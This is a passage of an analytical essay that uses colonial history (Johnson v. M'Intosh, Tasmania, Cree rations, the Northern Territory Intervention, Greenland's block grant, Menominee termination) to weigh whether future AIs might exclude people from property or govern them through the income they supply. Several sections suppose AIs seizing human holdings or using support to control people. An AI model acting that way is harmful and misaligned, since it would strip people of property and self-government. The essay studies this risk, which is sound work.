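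In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Native nations could not give private buyers a title that US courts would recognize. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the European powers, to avoid fighting over the same land, had agreed that the country that "discovered" it held the title against all other Europeans. The people already living there kept a right of occupancy, which let them live on the land and use it as they wished, but they could sell it only to that country. It could grant the land to settlers even before it had ended the Native right by purchase or conquest. The United States had inherited this position from Britain.

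This closely resembles what the If Anyone Builds It page predicts for AIs. Empires that distrusted and often fought one another still shared a rule that left out the people whose land they were dividing. *Property and Empire*, a legal study of the opinion, traces this rule to an imperial tradition that had a separate body of law for relations among "civilized" nations.

Marshall also wrote that conquered people should normally keep their property and that a conqueror who ignores this rule risks both reputation and power, which sounds much like Assadi's argument. But he made an exception for Native Americans, whom he described as warriors who lived mainly by hunting and could not be absorbed or governed. That description was false of many nations. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, by Carlos, Feir and Redish, cites a French traveller who in 1669 reported six square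 miles of cornfields around each Haudenosaunee village. No Native nation was a party to the case, so none could dispute Marshall's description in court.

Settlers' own property gave Marshall a reason for the exception. Almost all their titles traced back to grants the Crown or a later government had made while Native people still occupied the land. If Native people had been full owners, those grants would have been in doubt. Marshall wrote that a court could not question a principle if "the property of the great mass of the community originates in it". Assadi argues that owners protect outsiders' property to keep their own safe, but here the court kept settlers' property safe by limiting what outsiders could own.

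The rule that only the government could lawfully buy tribal land also kept settlers from bidding against one another. Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, explains this with a simple game. Suppose two settlers want two one-acre tracts that each resell for $3. If both bid low, each pays 2 cents for one tract and gains $2.98. If both bid high, each pays $1 and gains only $2. But if just one bids high, that settler gets both tracts and gains $4, so each is tempted to bid high. Kades reports that tribes typically received about 2 cents an acre or less, while the legal minimum price for settlers was $2.

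Native leaders objected to this system long before the ruling. In 1793 a group of them told American commissioners that they had never given the British king an exclusive right to buy their land, so he could not have passed one on. They said they would sell to whomever they pleased. But few people would pay much for a deed that American courts would not enforce.

### Whether anyone feared being next

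*Johnson* remains good law, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, but the right of occupancy became weaker. Singer's *Indian Title* (2017) contrasts two later Supreme Court decisions. In 1835 the court called the right "as sacred as the fee simple", meaning full ownership. In *Tee-Hit-Ton* (1955), it held that occupancy was not a property right unless Congress had recognised it, so the government could sell timber from a Tlingit group's land without compensating the group. The land was in Alaska, which Assadi uses to show how safe property is, and other landowners there had little reason to expect the same treatment.

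The earlier removals did not deter investors either. According to the historians Robert Lee and Claudio Saunt, bankers in the northern states and abroad helped finance the expulsion of 80,000 people from the East in the 1830s. They bought bonds and shares in ventures such as the New York and Mississippi Land Company, which speculated in Native land. Saunt never found them commenting on its morality. Carlos and colleagues write that settlers' property rights grew stronger as Indigenous rights weakened.

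Exclusion sometimes spread to people who had held land under a European legal system. In the 1848 treaty that ended the Mexican War, the United States promised to respect Mexican landowners' property in California. But from 1851 these owners had to prove their titles to a commission, and many lost land to legal costs even when they won. This gives Assadi some support, although the new victims were another conquered minority and the settlers themselves stayed safe.

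### Removal as a costly mistake

Assadi argues that taking nearly all Native land was not even in America's interest. Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming and give up the land they no longer needed. In Assadi's view, this policy was working, especially among the Cherokee, until Andrew Jackson abandoned it, both out of racism and because the government could not keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then stopped trusting American offers, which made later wars worse.

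Historians largely agree that the expulsions were avoidable. Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* describes them as a fiercely contested political choice, and a review in The Atlantic reports that most scholars accept this. The House of Representatives passed the removal bill by 102 votes to 97.

The removals were also expensive. The government budgeted $500,000 but spent about $75 million, according to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a newspaper review. Enforcing removal took 40 percent of federal spending in 1836, according to *This Land Is Not Your Land*, an essay carried by IBW21. But taxpayers paid for it, as they did for the standing army, while planters and speculators got the land. AIs that stood to gain from seizing property might likewise leave others to pay for the seizure.

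The contrast between Jefferson and Jackson is too sharp. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Native title within the state, and by 1803 he was suggesting that eastern tribes might move beyond the Mississippi. Other tribes also kept negotiating. Reviewing Stuart Banner's history of Native land loss in the London Review of Books, Eric Foner notes that the government kept acquiring land through treaties and sales, at least on paper, until the end of the century. Tribes may have had no better choice, even if they distrusted the offers.

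The Cherokee are also a difficult case for Assadi's condition of gradual integration. By the 1820s they had ploughs, mills and a written constitution, and some of them ran cotton plantations with enslaved workers. They were part of the settlers' economy, but their lack of equal standing in the settlers' law mattered more. Assadi could reply that this is why AIs and people should share one legal system from the start.

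### Conquerors who left property in place

Assadi's claim that conquerors seldom take everything is better supported. Spain gave an estate to a daughter of the Aztec ruler Moctezuma and later made some of his descendants nobles. Indian princes still ruled about two-fifths of India's territory when the British left in 1947. Britain had annexed several princely states in the decades before the rebellion of 1857, but it stopped afterward, partly because the annexations had helped provoke the rebellion.

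These conquerors were few in number and needed local rulers to collect taxes and keep order. In a story Assadi tells, some Mongols wanted to kill the people of northern China and turn their farmland into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the ruler to tax them instead. Thompson's patient ruler spares people for the same reason, because they produce something. This reasoning would not protect people who had nothing to offer but their existing property, and Assadi has to show that those people would be safe.

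### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total seizure that clearly benefited the power that carried it out. Britain began colonising Tasmania, a large island south of the Australian mainland, in 1803. In Assadi's account, Indigenous Tasmanians had been isolated for about 12,000 years, had lost most of their technology and had no authorities to negotiate with. After a brief war, Britain moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out.

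Colonists took all the Aboriginal land in Tasmania, but historians would dispute much of the rest. In 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people lived there in about nine nations, each with its own territory and leaders. The settler population grew roughly tenfold between 1817 and 1830, and sheep farmers took over the hunting grounds. Aboriginal resistance was serious enough that in 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a line to drive the fighters out, but they captured only two people.

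Negotiation did more than force to end the fighting. George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, travelled among the nations for several years and persuaded most of the survivors to stop. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they believed they had made an agreement with the governor. The government sent about 200 people to Flinders Island, where most died, many from chest infections. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had kept their side of the agreement. Only 47 were left when the settlement closed the next year. Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out. Many of those alive today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands, and the state has returned some land since 1995.

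Britain claimed Tasmania and the Australian mainland on the same basis, without treaties or payment, while its courts protected settlers' titles. Tasmania stands out for its death toll. Assadi blames the enormous gap in technology for what happened there, and thinks AIs and people will avoid a similar outcome because they will share a property system before the gap between them grows that wide. The size of the gap probably did matter, since the same empire signed a treaty with Māori, who had muskets and far outnumbered settlers. But misjudgment mattered too, because colonists who thought there was nobody to negotiate with had less reason to try, and AIs could make the same mistake about people.

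### Where AIs might draw the line

AIs would find it harder to exclude people if the two groups' property were closely mixed. In 1823, few settlers' titles depended on Native people having fully owned the land, and in Johnson v. M'Intosh the US Supreme Court ruled against the speculators whose titles did. AIs, by contrast, would get much of their first property from people, so their titles would depend on those people having owned it. AIs might also hold mortgages on human homes and shares in companies that people partly owned. Mixed ownership would not rule out a seizure, though, because a new law could confirm everything AIs already had and cancel only what people still held.

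It is easier for a group to keep excluding outsiders if its members can never become outsiders themselves. A settler in Ohio could be sure of never becoming Cherokee, just as an AI could be sure of never becoming human. Assadi's point about obsolescence holds only if AIs decide whose property to protect by how useful the owner is. They could instead protect the property of every AI, working or retired, and still exclude people.

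The line between people and AIs would be less clear if there were many kinds of AI with very different abilities, and some of them worked for human owners. It would be even less clear if people could upgrade themselves enough to keep doing useful work, which Assadi thinks possible. Assadi also argues that denying AIs all rights would create that line by giving them a common grievance against people. That seems right, but giving AIs rights would not by itself stop them from drawing the line later. Much would depend on whether they could read one another's intentions. AIs would have little to fear from a thief if they could verify that it would only ever rob people, but otherwise they would have more reason to treat any theft as a warning.

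### Property without self-government

People could keep all their property and still lose control of their societies. Assadi expects AIs to control most property eventually, whatever people do, and hopes only that people keep what they own. Carlos and colleagues separate ownership from sovereignty, the power to make and enforce the law in a territory. A Canadian who buys a house in the United States owns the house, but it remains under American law. Similarly, people might own land in a country where AIs set the taxes and building rules. Some Native families lost their allotments because they fell behind on taxes that other people had set.

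A group may own property without controlling it. Federal negotiators often paid for Native land with trust funds, which kept most of the money under federal control (Connolly, 2018). Officials invested much of it in state bonds that paid for roads, canals and railways. The Delawares' main fund was worth nearly $1 million, and their treaty required the President to invest it in "safe and profitable stocks" (*The Case of the Abstracted Indian Bonds*, Journal of the Civil War Era, 2022). After bonds belonging to several tribes' funds went missing from a government safe, the Delawares had to petition Congress in June 1862 when they wanted to exchange their municipal bonds for federal ones.

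## Support given in exchange for control

In a support-for-control bargain, a group receives food, money or services and loses decision-making power, either by agreement or because the stronger party imposes it. Nations that had lost their livelihood were in a worse position than the Delawares with their bonds, because the officials who controlled these nations' money also decided whether their people ate.

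Governments often confused three kinds of support. The first was payment for land, which was a debt. In the Robinson treaties of 1850, Anishinaabe nations gave up a vast territory north of Lakes Huron and Superior in return for yearly payments, which the Crown promised to raise if the land earned enough. The Crown last raised them in 1875, to $4 a person, although mining and logging there later made fortunes. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the Crown had dishonourably breached the treaties. By then governments had agreed to pay one group of these nations C$10 billion for past losses.

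Charity is help that the giver has no duty to provide and can stop at any time. Conditional welfare is a benefit that a law grants to people who meet requirements, which a legislature can change. A debtor has no right to add terms to an old debt, but a donor can attach almost any terms to a gift. An official who treated a payment owed for land as charity therefore gained power over the recipients without anyone passing a law.

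The bargain usually developed in four stages:

1. A group lost the livelihood that had let it refuse help.
2. The stronger party supplied food or money, often too little.
3. Officials attached conditions, such as where to live or what work to do.
4. The same officials took over the running of the support, and with it much of the community's daily life.

### The destruction of the bison

For more than 10,000 years, bison gave the peoples of the Great Plains meat, clothing, shelter and tools. They mixed dried meat with fat and berries to make pemmican, which kept for years and fed them during shortages. In the late 1860s several nations gave up large territories by treaty in return for payments and protected hunting grounds. In 1871, tanners in England and Germany worked out how to turn bison hides into commercial leather. Hide hunters came in large numbers, and the government did not enforce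 the treaties against them. Some generals encouraged their troops to join the killing, because they thought Native people would not settle on reservations while there were bison to hunt. Within two decades, the bison population fell from about 8 million to fewer than 500.

*The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) measures how the slaughter affected the people who depended on the herds. It counts a nation as exposed if bison were one of its main foods and its homeland overlapped the area of rapid slaughter, and compares these nations with others that had never relied on bison. As evidence of health, it uses the heights of nearly 9,000 Native people, which the anthropologist Franz Boas's team recorded around the 1890s. It tests whether the height gap between the two groups changed for people born after 1886, when the last stored bison meat would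 have run out.

Before the slaughter, people in the exposed nations were about 2.7 centimetres taller than those in the comparison group. People born afterwards lost 2 to 3 centimetres relative to that group, which removed nearly all of the advantage. The 1900 census also showed many more child deaths in the exposed nations. Only survivors could be measured, so the true effect on growth may have been larger.

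The economic damage lasted much longer. From 1945 to 2019, income per person on the exposed nations' reservations was about 25 percent, or $3,100 a year, lower, and the gap did not close. Farm productivity, allotment and later self-government arrangements did not explain the gap. The income evidence is weaker than the height evidence because nobody recorded incomes before the slaughter.

Access to credit explains part of the difference in recovery. Nations that were closer to a bank in 1870 did better over the following century. The federal Indian office also financed new work, but mostly farming, even for nations that had not farmed before. By 1930, men from bison nations far from a bank were more likely to work in agriculture and less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction. Federal reports from 1915 to 1920 show that former bison nations got a larger share of their income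 than other nations did from government rations and from leasing or selling land, and the land they sold could no longer support them later.

### Rations on the Canadian plains

Cree leaders foresaw the danger of famine before the bison were gone, and they insisted on a promise of help when they negotiated Treaty 6 with Canada in 1876. The treaty included that promise but let the chief superintendent of Indian affairs decide how much help was "necessary and sufficient", so the Cree had no right to any particular amount of food.

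By 1879 the bison herds had almost vanished from the Canadian plains. Thousands of hungry people gathered in the Cypress Hills, near the American border, where the police at Fort Walsh gave out food. Several Cree leaders wanted neighbouring reserves there, which would have given them a large shared territory. Edgar Dewdney, the federal Indian commissioner, wanted them on separate reserves farther north. Officials cut the rations in the hills and then closed the fort. Big Bear, the most prominent Cree leader who had refused Treaty 6, signed it in December 1882 because the people with him were starving.

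Prime Minister John A. Macdonald told Parliament that year that, to save money, agents were "refusing food until the Indians are on the verge of starvation." The opposition complained that he was spending too much. Macdonald's defenders point out that relief was already a large expense for a young country, while the historian James Daschuk describes food rotting in government storehouses near people who had none. Historians still argue about how much officials wanted to save money and how much they wanted to subdue the Cree. Smaller rations served both aims, because they cost less and made people more likely to obey.

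In April 1885, during a Métis uprising farther south, men from Big Bear's band killed nine people at Frog Lake. One was the Indian agent, Thomas Quinn, who was known for refusing requests for food. The government put down the uprising, hanged eight Indigenous men that November and tightened its hold on the reserves. Agents began to require anyone leaving a reserve to carry a pass. No law authorised the pass system, but agents could withhold rations from people who ignored it. Reserve farmers also needed a permit to sell their crops, which made it harder to earn enough to live without rations.

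American officials also threatened to end the Sioux's rations in 1876, but they did it to get a single agreement signed. Canadian officials used the threat to govern people from week to week.

### The Northern Territory Intervention

A government can also control people through cash benefits. Many Aboriginal families in Australia's Northern Territory lived and worked on cattle stations until the late 1960s, when owners dismissed many of them because of equal-pay rules and new machinery. Welfare benefits and a job scheme run by community organisations later supplied much of the income in remote communities.

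In June 2007 an official inquiry reported widespread sexual abuse of children in Aboriginal communities in Australia's Northern Territory. Its first recommendation was that governments genuinely consult Aboriginal people about what to do. Within a week, John Howard's federal government announced an emergency programme, known as the Intervention, without consulting them.

The new laws covered 73 communities. The government took compulsory five-year leases over most of the townships, banned alcohol, sent in its own managers and started to close the community job scheme. It also introduced income management, which set aside half of a person's benefits for approved items such as food, clothing and rent. People later spent that half with a card that worked only in approved shops. Income management applied to almost everyone on benefits in these communities, including pensioners and parents nobody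 suspected of neglect.

Parliament suspended the Racial Discrimination Act for these measures because they singled out Aboriginal communities. It restored the Act at the end of 2010, after extending income management to some welfare recipients of all backgrounds across the territory. About 90 percent of the people under income management were still Aboriginal.

Protecting children was a good reason to act, and some Aboriginal women welcomed income management because it helped them refuse relatives who wanted money for drink. But later research found little sign that it worked. A study of ten community shops found no improvement in fruit and vegetable sales and no fall in tobacco sales. Economists who used the staggered start dates found that school attendance dropped for several months before returning to its old level, and that babies exposed to the policy before birth weighed less. In 2014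 evaluators who carried out a large study for the federal government found no substantial evidence that income management had met its aims, and concluded that it had made many people more dependent on welfare.

The policy was meant to teach people to manage money, but it left them with fewer decisions to make. Its effects are hard to separate from those of the extra police and health checks that arrived at the same time, and nobody ran a randomised trial, but researchers using quite different data all failed to find the promised benefits.

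### The Eastern Cherokee casino

A people can receive support without losing its autonomy. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians descends largely from Cherokee who avoided removal from North Carolina in the 1830s. In the mid-1990s the tribe opened a casino on its reservation and began sharing part of the profits equally among all adult members. The payments averaged about $6,000 a year, and members received them whether or not they worked.

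Researchers were already following 1,420 local children, 350 of them American Indian, when the casino opened. In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2008) used data on these children to study the effects of the payments. The youngest children spent about six years as minors in homes that received payments, and the oldest only about two. The researchers compared these age groups and used non-Indian families to check for other changes in the area. This separated the effect of the payments fairly well from the effect of having better-off parents.

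In the poorest homes, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21. It also made children 22 percent less likely to have committed a minor crime at 16 or 17. Parents did not work less. When the payments lifted families out of poverty, their children had fewer psychiatric symptoms, according to *Annual Research Review*, a survey of American cash programmes.

The money does not seem to have made people politically passive either. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) matched the same families to voting records. The payments raised later turnout in US elections by 8 to 20 percentage points among children from poorer homes, but had no effect on parents' turnout. This is evidence about individual citizens in national elections, so it does not show that the tribe as a whole gained power.

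The payments did carry a condition for young members, who could collect their own money at 18 if they had finished high school but otherwise had to wait until 21. This resembles the conditions that Canadian agents attached to rations, except that the recipients' own government ran the scheme. Members who disliked the rule could vote for a different tribal council.

The tribe still depended partly on outsiders. Federal law requires the Interior Secretary to approve a tribe's plan for sharing casino profits, and a casino like this one needs an agreement with the state. Competition is also a risk. In 2021 the Catawba Indian Nation opened a rival casino in North Carolina despite the Eastern Band's objections.

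### Greenland's block grant

Greenland is a self-governing territory within the Kingdom of Denmark, with about 57,000 people, nearly nine in ten of them Inuit. Denmark pays Greenland's government an annual block grant, which supplies about half of its revenue. A 2009 law set the grant at 3.4 billion kroner and linked it to Danish prices and wages. It has since passed 4 billion kroner, or more than 70,000 kroner (roughly $10,000) per resident.

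Greenland is extremely dependent on Danish money by the usual measures, yet its parliament decides how to spend that money and makes its own policy on schools, health, fishing and mining. In 2021 it banned uranium mining, which blocked a large project that foreign investors had spent years preparing. Under an earlier and weaker form of home rule, Greenland left the European Economic Community in 1985 while Denmark stayed in. The 2009 self-government law recognises Greenlanders as a people with a right to self-determination. They can choose independence in a referendum, although the Danish Parliament must consent to the terms.

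Danish support worked very differently in the 1950s and 1960s, when officials in Copenhagen planned Greenland's economy and encouraged people to leave small settlements for larger towns. From 1966 to 1970, doctors fitted about 4,500 women and girls with contraceptive coils, many without their consent. One aim was to slow population growth, which was making services more expensive. Denmark apologised in 2025. Denmark funded Greenland in both periods, so dependence on Danish money cannot by itself explain the loss of control.

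The grant still limits one decision, whether to become independent. In a poll in January 2025, 56 percent of Greenlanders said they would vote for independence, but 45 percent said they would not want it if their standard of living fell. The 2009 law also makes Greenland pay for most of the new responsibilities it takes over, and reduces the grant by half of any mineral income above 75 million kroner a year. These terms make extra autonomy expensive, but they do not let Danish officials punish Greenland for a particular decision.

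### What made the difference

Four features separate these arrangements. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| | Conditions from outside | Who could stop the support | Who ran it | How long people could manage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canadian plains, 1880s** | Moving to reserves, working, later staying there | Local officials, immediately | Indian agents | Days or weeks |
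| **Northern Territory, from 2007** | Spending half on approved items | Federal government | Federal agencies | Probably weeks, for many households |
| **Eastern Cherokee** | Federal approval of the payment plan; agreement with the state | The tribe, or outsiders through gambling law | The tribe | A long time for most families, which had other income |
| **Greenland since 2009** | None on how to spend it | Danish Parliament, by changing a negotiated law | Greenland's government | Perhaps months before deep cuts to services |

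Where people stayed in charge, the support came with few outside conditions and went to a government that ran its own affairs. But the comparison cannot show that these features caused the autonomy. The Eastern Cherokee and the Greenlanders already had governments that could negotiate, so they could get money on better terms, while the starving Cree had very little to bargain with.

It is easy to measure dependence badly. The share of income that comes from outside says little about whether a group can refuse a demand. It matters more how long the group could last if the support stopped. If *R* is what it has saved, *N* is what it needs each year in an emergency, and *Y* is what it can then earn for itself, it can last for:

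*T* = *R* / (*N* − *Y*)

Suppose two nations each spend 100 a year, with 60 coming from a government and 40 from their own earnings. The first has 10 in savings and can't cut its spending or earn more. If the support stops, it will be short 60 a year, and its savings will last two months. The second has 40 in savings, could get by on 80 a year and could raise its earnings to 60. It would be short 20 a year, so its savings would last two years. Both get 60 percent of their income from the government, but if a court takes a year to restore an unlawfully stopped payment, only the second has enough money to sue and wait for the ruling.

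Stored pemmican once let the Plains nations last a long time without outside support (a long *T*), and they could refill their stores by hunting. When they depended on weekly rations, they had almost no *T*. Greenland's *T* is also fairly short for a country, but a statute makes a sudden cut in its support unlikely. Legal protection and the ability to last without support can therefore partly substitute for each other, and a group with neither is in the most danger.

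### A guaranteed income from AI profits

If AI does most of the work, people might live on a share of the income it produces. Politicians have begun to propose early versions of this. In June 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest American AI companies, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and an initial 5 percent dividend would pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year. In Britain, member of Parliament Liam Byrne has proposed a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

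A $1,000 payment supplements wages, and losing it would hurt most people only a little. The fund would have to be worth $140 trillion to pay everyone $20,000 a year at the same rate. Losing that payment would hurt the people who lived on it far more, so a scheme that looks harmless now could become much riskier as it grew, even if its rules stayed the same.

Sanders's fund does well on two of the four features. Everyone would receive the money, and an independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public, which would give citizens some say over the companies. But the fund would be created by an ordinary law, and Congress could repeal that law or change the commission's powers, much as Australia's Parliament suspended the Racial Discrimination Act.

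The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public campaign, wants the payment to be permanent and unconditional so that people have bargaining power and the "freedom to say no". This is a good argument about employers, because someone with a secure income can turn down a bad job. The Cherokee payments also suggest that such people would not simply stop working. But the income does not help anyone say no to whoever pays it.

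Duvenaud expects politics to become much harsher once citizens depend on one fund for all their income. People can now get richer without making anyone else poorer, but these citizens would gain mainly at one another's expense. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares them to "a bunch of baby birds cheeping" for the same food. Even if the fund grew every year, their work would not be what made it grow. Each group would have a reason to argue that others deserved less, and the government would have to judge whose way of life was worth paying for. Duvenaud thinks this would threaten liberalism, which relies on people leaving one another alone.

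Alaska has had a mild version of this fight. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 on a promise of much larger dividends, and the next year he tried to make deep cuts to state funding for the university. Most Alaskans also have jobs or pensions, and the fight would presumably be fiercer if the dividend were their only income.

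Deciding who qualifies for support would give the payer another kind of control. Wiblin points out in the same interview that a payment to every person would become more expensive as families grew, so it would probably come with limits on having children. Denmark's treatment of Greenlandic women shows the harm that can result when the people who pay for services also decide about births. Duvenaud adds that hybrids of humans and AI might one day claim to count as human. Whoever ruled on that claim would also affect how much support was left for everyone else.

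### Owning the source of the income

People could own the AI companies or have a constitutional right to the income, so that they would not need to lobby for it. Either would be safer than a payment that officials can change every year, though less secure than it sounds.

Duvenaud agrees that ownership is worth trying but doubts it would be enough. When he gave the interview in August 2025, the leading AI companies were mostly private, so ordinary investors had little share in the new wealth, like the aristocrats whom industry left behind. That may soon change, as *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are moving towards selling shares to the public. But people with no savings cannot buy shares, and anyone who sold theirs in a bad year would have no wages to buy them back.

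A public fund avoids that problem because nobody can sell their part of it. Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually support such funds. Oil stays in the ground until somebody pumps it, while an AI company can lose its lead to a rival. A fund that held shares in many kinds of business would be safer than one that held only today's leading AI companies.

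A constitutional right to income has to protect the payment itself. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's Permanent Fund, but when the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, the state's supreme court ruled that the amount was up to the legislature and the governor. The payment also has to keep up with prices. Families under Treaty 6 still receive $5 a person each year, the sum their ancestors accepted in 1876. Greenland's grant avoids this problem by rising with Danish prices and wages. In an economy transformed by AI, though, even that formula might leave people with a shrinking share of what the country could afford.

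The timing of support may matter more than its legal form. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where the government depends on oil income and gives many royal relatives paid positions but little political freedom, with Norway, which has shared its oil wealth much more widely. Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil. Citizens who wanted AI income to be shared as widely as Norway's oil wealth would therefore need to secure it early.

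Savings would help less than they do now. In the formula, a long *T* protects a group because it gives people time to find another income or win a lawsuit. If there were no work, a family with ten years' savings could refuse a demand for ten years and would then have to give in. The payer might also control the bank that held the savings. People would be safer if they kept some land, power supplies and machines they could run themselves, so they could meet basic needs for as long as necessary. This would be expensive and would look wasteful in good years.

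A public fund could make the government dependent on AI companies too. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want government investment partly as insurance against regulation. A government that paid its citizens from AI profits would lose money whenever it restricted the companies, and voters would feel the loss in their own payments. Citizens might own half of each company and still be reluctant to use their votes against it. To avoid this, a country could fund the payments from a broad tax base and keep the regulator's budget separate from the fund.

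Perhaps none of this would matter if supporting people took few enough resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, argues that superintelligent AIs with even slight concern for people could keep humanity comfortable using a tiny share of their resources, while people permanently lost any chance of real power. It contrasts this with conquered populations, who suffered because their conquerors wanted something from them. AIs that needed nothing from people would not have that reason to mistreat them.

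Governments have used support to control people without seeking their labour or money. Canadian officials starved the Cree to save on food and settle them where the government chose. The Australian government decided how Aboriginal pensioners spent their money because it believed it was protecting children. An AI system that cared about people could have similar motives, and might have firm views about what was good for them.

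## The capacity to govern, and how lost powers were regained

When outside agents run a community's food supply, schools and courts, the community gets little practice at running them, and may not be able to if the agents later hand these powers back. A people's own councils, courts and offices therefore affect how much power it can exercise. They also affect how much lost power it can regain, because somebody has to hold the members together, draft demands and find allies.

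### The Menominee and termination

In the early 1950s the Menominee of Wisconsin owned a large forest, a sawmill, a hospital and three power plants. They paid nearly all the costs of running their reservation, so Congress considered them ready for termination. This meant ending federal recognition, federal services and federal protection of their land. Herzberg (1978), in *The Menominee Indians*, calls their prosperity "more apparent than real". It depended on exemptions from taxes and state licensing rules, and the mill's purpose was to provide jobs rather than profits.

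Congress wanted the Menominee to consent to termination. They had asked Congress to release some of the tribe's money so that each member could receive $1,500, and Senator Arthur Watkins told them they would have to accept termination first. A small number of members voted to accept it in principle. Within a month the tribe reversed the vote, knowing that this would probably cost them the payments, but Watkins kept telling Congress that the Menominee had agreed. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the Menominee Termination Act in June 1954.

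The Menominee lost their courts in much the same way. In April 1954 a federal official and the tribe's own lawyer urged its general council, which was open to all adult members, to accept state jurisdiction. The official suggested this would save much of the $40,000 the tribe spent each year on law and order. Only 99 members attended, and they voted 78 to 11 in favour. The change saved less than $7,000. In October the council voted 70 to 0 to ask Congress to undo the change. Congress had acted on the first vote within four months, but it ignored the second. According to Herzberg, the Menominee traditionally decided by consensus and often reconsidered a vote, so Congress had treated a preliminary vote as a final decision.

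Termination took effect on 30 April 1961. The reservation became a Wisconsin county, and a new company, Menominee Enterprises, took over the forest and the mill. Each member on the tribal roll received a bond and 100 shares, but trustees voted the shares, and members could vote only to elect the trustees. A bank voted nearly 41 percent of the shares on behalf of children and of adults whom officials considered incompetent, although nobody had held hearings on the adults' competence.

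The tribe's services soon failed. Menominee families had paid $38 a year for complete medical care. The tribe spent more than $300,000 trying to bring its hospital up to state standards, but the building needed another $50,000 of work, which the federal government refused to pay for. The hospital closed in January 1961, leaving the county without a resident doctor. More than a quarter of the Menominee who were later tested for tuberculosis reacted positively. The tribe also sold its power plants, which had supplied households with free electricity, and many families who could not pay the new owner's bills went back to kerosene lamps.

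The Bureau of Indian Affairs had managed the mill for so long that few Menominee had the training to take over. The company hired managers from a large western mill, who bought trucks that were too wide for the reservation's roads. The managers had the roads widened, but the loaded trucks sank into them. The company had six presidents in ten years, and only one was Menominee.

The Menominee tribe's cash reserve fell from $10.4 million in 1954 to $1.75 million in 1961 and under $60,000 in 1972. About three-quarters of the $12.3 million the tribe had spent by 1960 went to its own members, mostly in payments that the Termination Act required. The tribe could no longer use that money to run a hospital or get through a bad year for timber.

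Termination did not save the government money either. In 1953 the Menominee paid all but $59,000 of their reservation's expenses. Over the next two decades, they and their county received more than $20 million in federal and state aid. For several years the state made families hand over or pledge their company bonds to qualify for welfare, and by 1969 it owned more than $1 million worth of the bonds.

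### How the Menominee won restoration

To raise money, Menominee Enterprises and a developer flooded several small lakes to make a single large lake, with 2,600 building lots for holiday homes. The company's rules required the holders of two-thirds of its shares to approve any land sale, but the trustees decided that this meant two-thirds of the trustees.

In 1970 the Menominee social worker Ada Deer, James White and others formed a group called DRUMS to stop the sales. Most Menominee who voted wanted to dissolve the voting trust, but the bank used its block of votes to keep it. DRUMS then began collecting proxies, which let one person vote on behalf of many others. In the Newberry Library's *Menominee Restoration*, Shirley Daly, who took part in the campaign, called this "a White man's trick that we learned about." Once DRUMS controlled the company, it could use the company's resources to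 lobby for the return of federal recognition.

The campaign came at a good time. In 1970 President Richard Nixon had rejected forced termination in favour of self-determination, and all of Wisconsin's senators and congressmen supported the Menominee, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs. Nixon signed the Menominee Restoration Act on 22 December 1973. In April 1975 the government took the tribe's land back into trust, but the tribe kept authority to manage its property and businesses. Deer described the arrangement as "Federal protection without Federal domination", according to the Bureau's *Menominee Land Restored to Reservation Status* (1975). The tribe reopened its membership roll, set up a police force and wrote new legal codes, and in 1979 it elected its first legislature under a new constitution.

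Restoration did not return the thousands of acres that the company had sold to outsiders, and it could not undo years of missed medical care. Still, the Menominee recovered far more than the Klamath of Oregon, whom Congress terminated under a different plan. Most of the Klamath took their shares of the tribe's property as individual payments, and the government sold much of their forest to fund them. Congress recognised the Klamath again in 1986 but did not return their reservation.

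The company that had shut the Menominee out of decisions had also kept most of their land together, so DRUMS had only one institution to take over. Favourable politics in Washington mattered at least as much, since Congress had ignored a unanimous Menominee vote in 1954. But without organisers, the Menominee could easily have missed that opportunity.

### Taking over federal programmes

The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 gave other tribes a way to take over services that federal agencies had run for them. It works roughly as follows:

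1. A tribe proposes to run a programme, such as a clinic, a school or a police force.
2. The agency must agree unless it can establish one of a few permitted reasons for refusing.
3. The tribe gets about as much money as the agency would have spent, and often hires the same staff.
4. The tribe can hand the programme back. The agency can also take it back in serious cases, for instance if the tribe endangers people's health or badly mismanages the money.

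Tribes now enter into hundreds of these contracts a year, worth billions of dollars, according to *Facilitating Tribal Co-Management of Federal Public Lands* (Washburn, 2022).

At first the Act gave tribes more work than power. Kalt (2022) explains in *American Indian Self-Determination Through Self-Governance* that tribes had to run the programmes under federal priorities and procedures. Agencies whose budgets and jobs were at stake stalled, demanded burdensome reports and failed to cover tribes' overhead costs. Congress responded in 1988 with a pilot scheme that let tribes redesign programmes and move money between them, and made the scheme permanent in 1994.

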